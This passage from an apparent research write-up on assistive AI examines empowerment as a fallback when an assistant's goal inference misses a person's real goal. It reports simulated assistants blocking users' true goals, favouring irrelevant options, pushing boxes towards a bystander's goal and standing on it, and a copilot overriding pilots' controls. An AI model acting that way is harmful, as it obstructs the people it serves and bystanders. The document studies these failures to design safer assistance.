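| Weighting with c_emp = 0.1 | Sixth wait |

(For weighting, the assistant expects to save the person one step by helping with A, or to add 0.32 bits of empowerment by moving the block.)

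A designer could also get a fast alarm at β = 1 by replacing random behaviour with a model of someone who is stuck. If a stuck person waits 90% of the time, each wait is 4.3 times as likely under this model as under goal A, and the alarm goes off at the third wait. The model doesn't have to include the goal the person is stuck in front of. But people also stop to think, rest or answer the phone, which could cause false alarms. Counting only waits beside something the assistant has moved would avoid many of these.

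Once the fallback is on, the assistant frees the goal only if moving the block raises its estimate of the person's empowerment. In one step, a person in an open part of the grid can stay put or reach any of four neighbouring cells. A block on one of those cells reduces the five options to four, so moving it out of the way adds log₂ 5 − log₂ 4 = 0.32 bits of empowerment.

This gain depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. If it looks far enough ahead for the person to reach every free cell, the block takes away one reachable cell wherever it stands, so moving it off the goal adds no empowerment unless that also opens a passage. Du and colleagues' empowerment assistant succeeded every time in layouts where blocks trapped the person, but freeing someone from a trap adds much more empowerment than unblocking one cell. Those trials also used the empowerment method from the start, so they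 don't show that it would help someone after goal inference had blocked a goal in open space.

### Whether empowerment is a safe fallback

Empowerment still needs a model of what the person can do, even though it doesn't need a list of goals. In the grid, the assistant assumed that the person could step into any adjacent free cell. Suppose a wheelchair user goes around a raised step, and the assistant doesn't know that the wheelchair can't climb it. The detour fits no listed goal, so the alarm goes off. The same mistake then spoils the assistant's attempt at empowerment, because it clears a path over the step, which it thinks lets the person reach the places beyond.

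Even with a correct model, the assistant can empower a person in ways that don't matter to them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a board of switches. For three steps, the assistant can either let the person use seven switches or let them pursue any of four goals:

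- With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment gives the person the switches, which makes every goal unattainable. It makes the same choice if it counts only end states, as Du and colleagues do, because the switches can end up in 64 patterns while the goals allow only five outcomes. In a real room, a fallback could likewise favour giving someone control over the lights while leaving the block where it is.

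The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. In these environments, empowerment ranked situations fairly similarly to a score based on how attainable the goals were, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. But making every outcome a goal makes agreement more likely, because empowerment then never counts influence over things the person doesn't care about.

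One remedy is to measure how well the person could attain each of many goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes

power = log₂ Σ C(goal)^ζ

C is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reaching one goal for certain counts for more than a 50% chance at each of two. This measure can account for people's limited planning, which ordinary empowerment does not. The switches don't affect it if no goal involves them.

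The assistant then needs a set of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. If the alarm went off because either of these was wrong, the fallback may repeat the error. Treating every state as a possible goal avoids leaving out any goals, but it also makes every pattern of switches a goal. The measure therefore works best as a fallback when the designer can say which parts of the world matter without saying what the person wants from them.

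#### Errors in estimating empowerment

Exact empowerment is often too slow to compute, so assistants rely on approximations. Du and colleagues tested one that measures how widely the end states of random actions vary. In the corner layout, it succeeded in 99% of trials and took 8.79 steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the more direct estimate. They explain that the inaccurate estimate can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal, which is the failure the fallback is supposed to repair.

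*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns from experience how much a person's actions affect the future. Its quantity, effective empowerment, adds up the following over time:

average of log [P(future state | state, action) / P(future state | state)]

The learned method did better than random help in all three Overcooked kitchens tested. In the two kitchens with the smaller margins, it scored 72.00 and 8.40, while random help scored 59.36 and 6.02. But the cooks were simulated, and the method learns by trial and error, so an assistant couldn't start it from scratch in the middle of a failed task.

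Effective empowerment also differs from ordinary empowerment in that it depends on what people actually do rather than what they could do. If someone always waits in a certain situation, their action there carries no information and the expression above is zero. The assistant therefore needs to have learned from other situations that moving a block leads to states where people's actions matter more. If its training data came only from people with listed goals, it may not have learned this about the place where C is.

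The paper does prove a link between effective empowerment and reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (average reward)

The proof assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann model, that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the person and the assistant can together reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The result is an average over possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing for the particular person who wants C. An irreversible block on C also violates the assumption that every state can be reached.

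#### Other people and permanent mistakes

A block that the assistant moves out of one person's way may end up in someone else's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 400 random 5 × 5 layouts. The table shows how often a bystander had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
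|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By this measure, switching to empowerment would usually leave bystanders no worse off, and it could leave them much better off when the assistant is powerful. The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. But the assistant that raised empowerment sometimes pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. The researchers did not see this with goal inference.

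They also trained an assistant to raise both people's empowerment equally. This joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. In a shared space, an assistant's fallback therefore needs some protection for bystanders, and the user may have to accept slower help.

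Empowerment measures what the person can do from now on. If the assistant has thrown away an ingredient or glued down a block, the fallback can only improve the options that remain.

### When to hand back control instead

Handing back control avoids most of these problems, because the assistant doesn't have to estimate empowerment and moves nothing into anyone's way. But the person has to be able to finish the task alone, so a simple rule for choosing between the two would be:

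use empowerment if E(person with help) − E(person alone) > δ; otherwise hand back control

In the centre layout of the grid, a person surrounded by four blocks has no empowerment without help, so the assistant should choose empowerment under any sensible δ. A person whose robot arm already reaches everything on the table gains almost no empowerment from help, so the assistant should hand back control.

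The rule can underestimate the needs of someone who steers badly, because it counts what they could reach with the right actions. Du and colleagues simulated a pilot who took a wrong action 30% of the time. The pilot landed successfully in 11.6% of episodes when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot that also raised empowerment. Neither copilot could see where the pilot wanted to land. A false alarm for a clumsy person may do less harm than it seems, if the assistant responds by steadying the machine instead of handing back full control.

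Steadying the machine also takes away some of the person's control. The 20 people who flew with the empowerment copilot rated the statement that it often overrode useful controls 4.5 out of 7 on average. The ordinary copilot's average was 5.35, which was not significantly different. An assistant that uses empowerment in shared control should therefore still have a limit on its share of the movement, so that the person can overpower it.

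### Leaving the fallback

An assistant that uses the same threshold to enter and leave the fallback can switch back and forth, withdrawing each kind of help before it has done any good. In the joint-inference example, the person takes ten steps towards A and then 14 towards C, which lowers the probability of A to 93.4%. One more step towards A raises it to 96.5% and turns the fallback off, and two steps towards C then turn the fallback on again.

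Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving. If the fallback turns on below 95% and off only above 99%, the same person would have to take three steps towards A in a row to turn it off. An override needs more than a second threshold, because the old posterior would send the assistant straight back to A. A workable rule might be:

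1. When the fallback turns on, the assistant returns its goal posterior to the prior and updates it only with later moves.
2. It leaves the fallback when one goal has at least 99% of the new posterior and explains those moves at least 20 times as well as random behaviour does.
3. It begins with help that the person can easily undo.
4. If the alarm goes off again, the assistant returns to the fallback and multiplies the 20 by another 20 before it can next leave.

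The second step uses the same factor-of-20 test that could hold back irreversible help, so with β = 1 someone who walks straight to A again passes after five moves. Further alarms raise this to 9 moves the next time and 14 the time after. Someone who walks towards C keeps getting the slower but safer help until the task ends or the assistant adds C to its list.

Someone who wants D can still pass the test, but each time their corrections turn the fallback on again, the wait grows, from about 16 moves to 32 and then 48. The assistant can repeat the mistake, but less and less often. If the prior already favours A heavily, the designer should use a flatter one after an alarm.

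### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published system that connects a test for a missing goal to an empowerment fallback, although a brief search could have missed one. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, come close in one respect, since their coding assistant does the predictable work and leaves decisions to the programmer. For each training example, a language model estimates how likely the programmer's next words of code were. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies

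−log₂ P(continuation | code so far) < η

In the user study, η was 4, so a continuation had to have a probability above about 6%. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

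Ellis and colleagues show that an assistant can give real people this kind of useful help without inferring a goal. But the assistant stops when it is uncertain what comes next, much as an uncertainty-based switching rule does. If it were sure of an ordinary continuation and the programmer had something unusual in mind, it would write the wrong code. The programmer can reject a suggestion, but the method has no mechanism for responding to repeated rejections.

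The grid that Du and colleagues built would be a good place to test a complete system. The true goal should be on the list in some trials and missing in others. In a third set, it should lie just behind a listed goal, where tests of fit are weakest. Some simulated people should wait when blocked, while others push back or move clumsily. The experiment would compare several assistants in the same layouts:

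| Assistant | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Goal inference alone | How often wrong guesses block the person |
| Fallback triggered by uncertainty | How many of those failures the existing rule prevents |
| Joint inference, override and weighting | How much each way of using misfit adds |
| Fallback triggered by someone who knows the true goal | Whether empowerment can repair the harm when detection is perfect |
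| Control handed back after an alarm | When active help is necessary |
| Empowerment throughout | Whether inferring goals is worth the risk |

If the perfectly timed switch in the fourth comparison still leaves the block on the goal, the designer needs a better measure of empowerment, and a faster alarm won't help. If that switch works and the others don't, the problem is detection.

For every trial, the researchers should record the posterior when each block lands, the time of the alarm, whether the assistant then frees the goal, and how often it enters and leaves the fallback. With 100 trials per condition, as Du and colleagues used, the standard error on a 55% success rate is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 5% would take closer to 1,000 trials. The researchers should also repeat the test with more blocks,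 a bystander, and blocks that nobody can move a second time.

A test in NOPA's apartments would be more realistic. Researchers could train the goal-proposing network on four types of chore and have the person do the fifth. They could then compare ordinary NOPA with a version that switches to empowerment when the person's actions rule out all 20 goals several times in a row.

A study with real people would have to follow the simulations, because simulated people don't get tired, adapt to bad help or give up. Participants should include people who have difficulty using their steering device to object, and the researchers should ask everyone afterwards what they were trying to do. Otherwise, researchers using only the logs could count someone who settled for A as a success.
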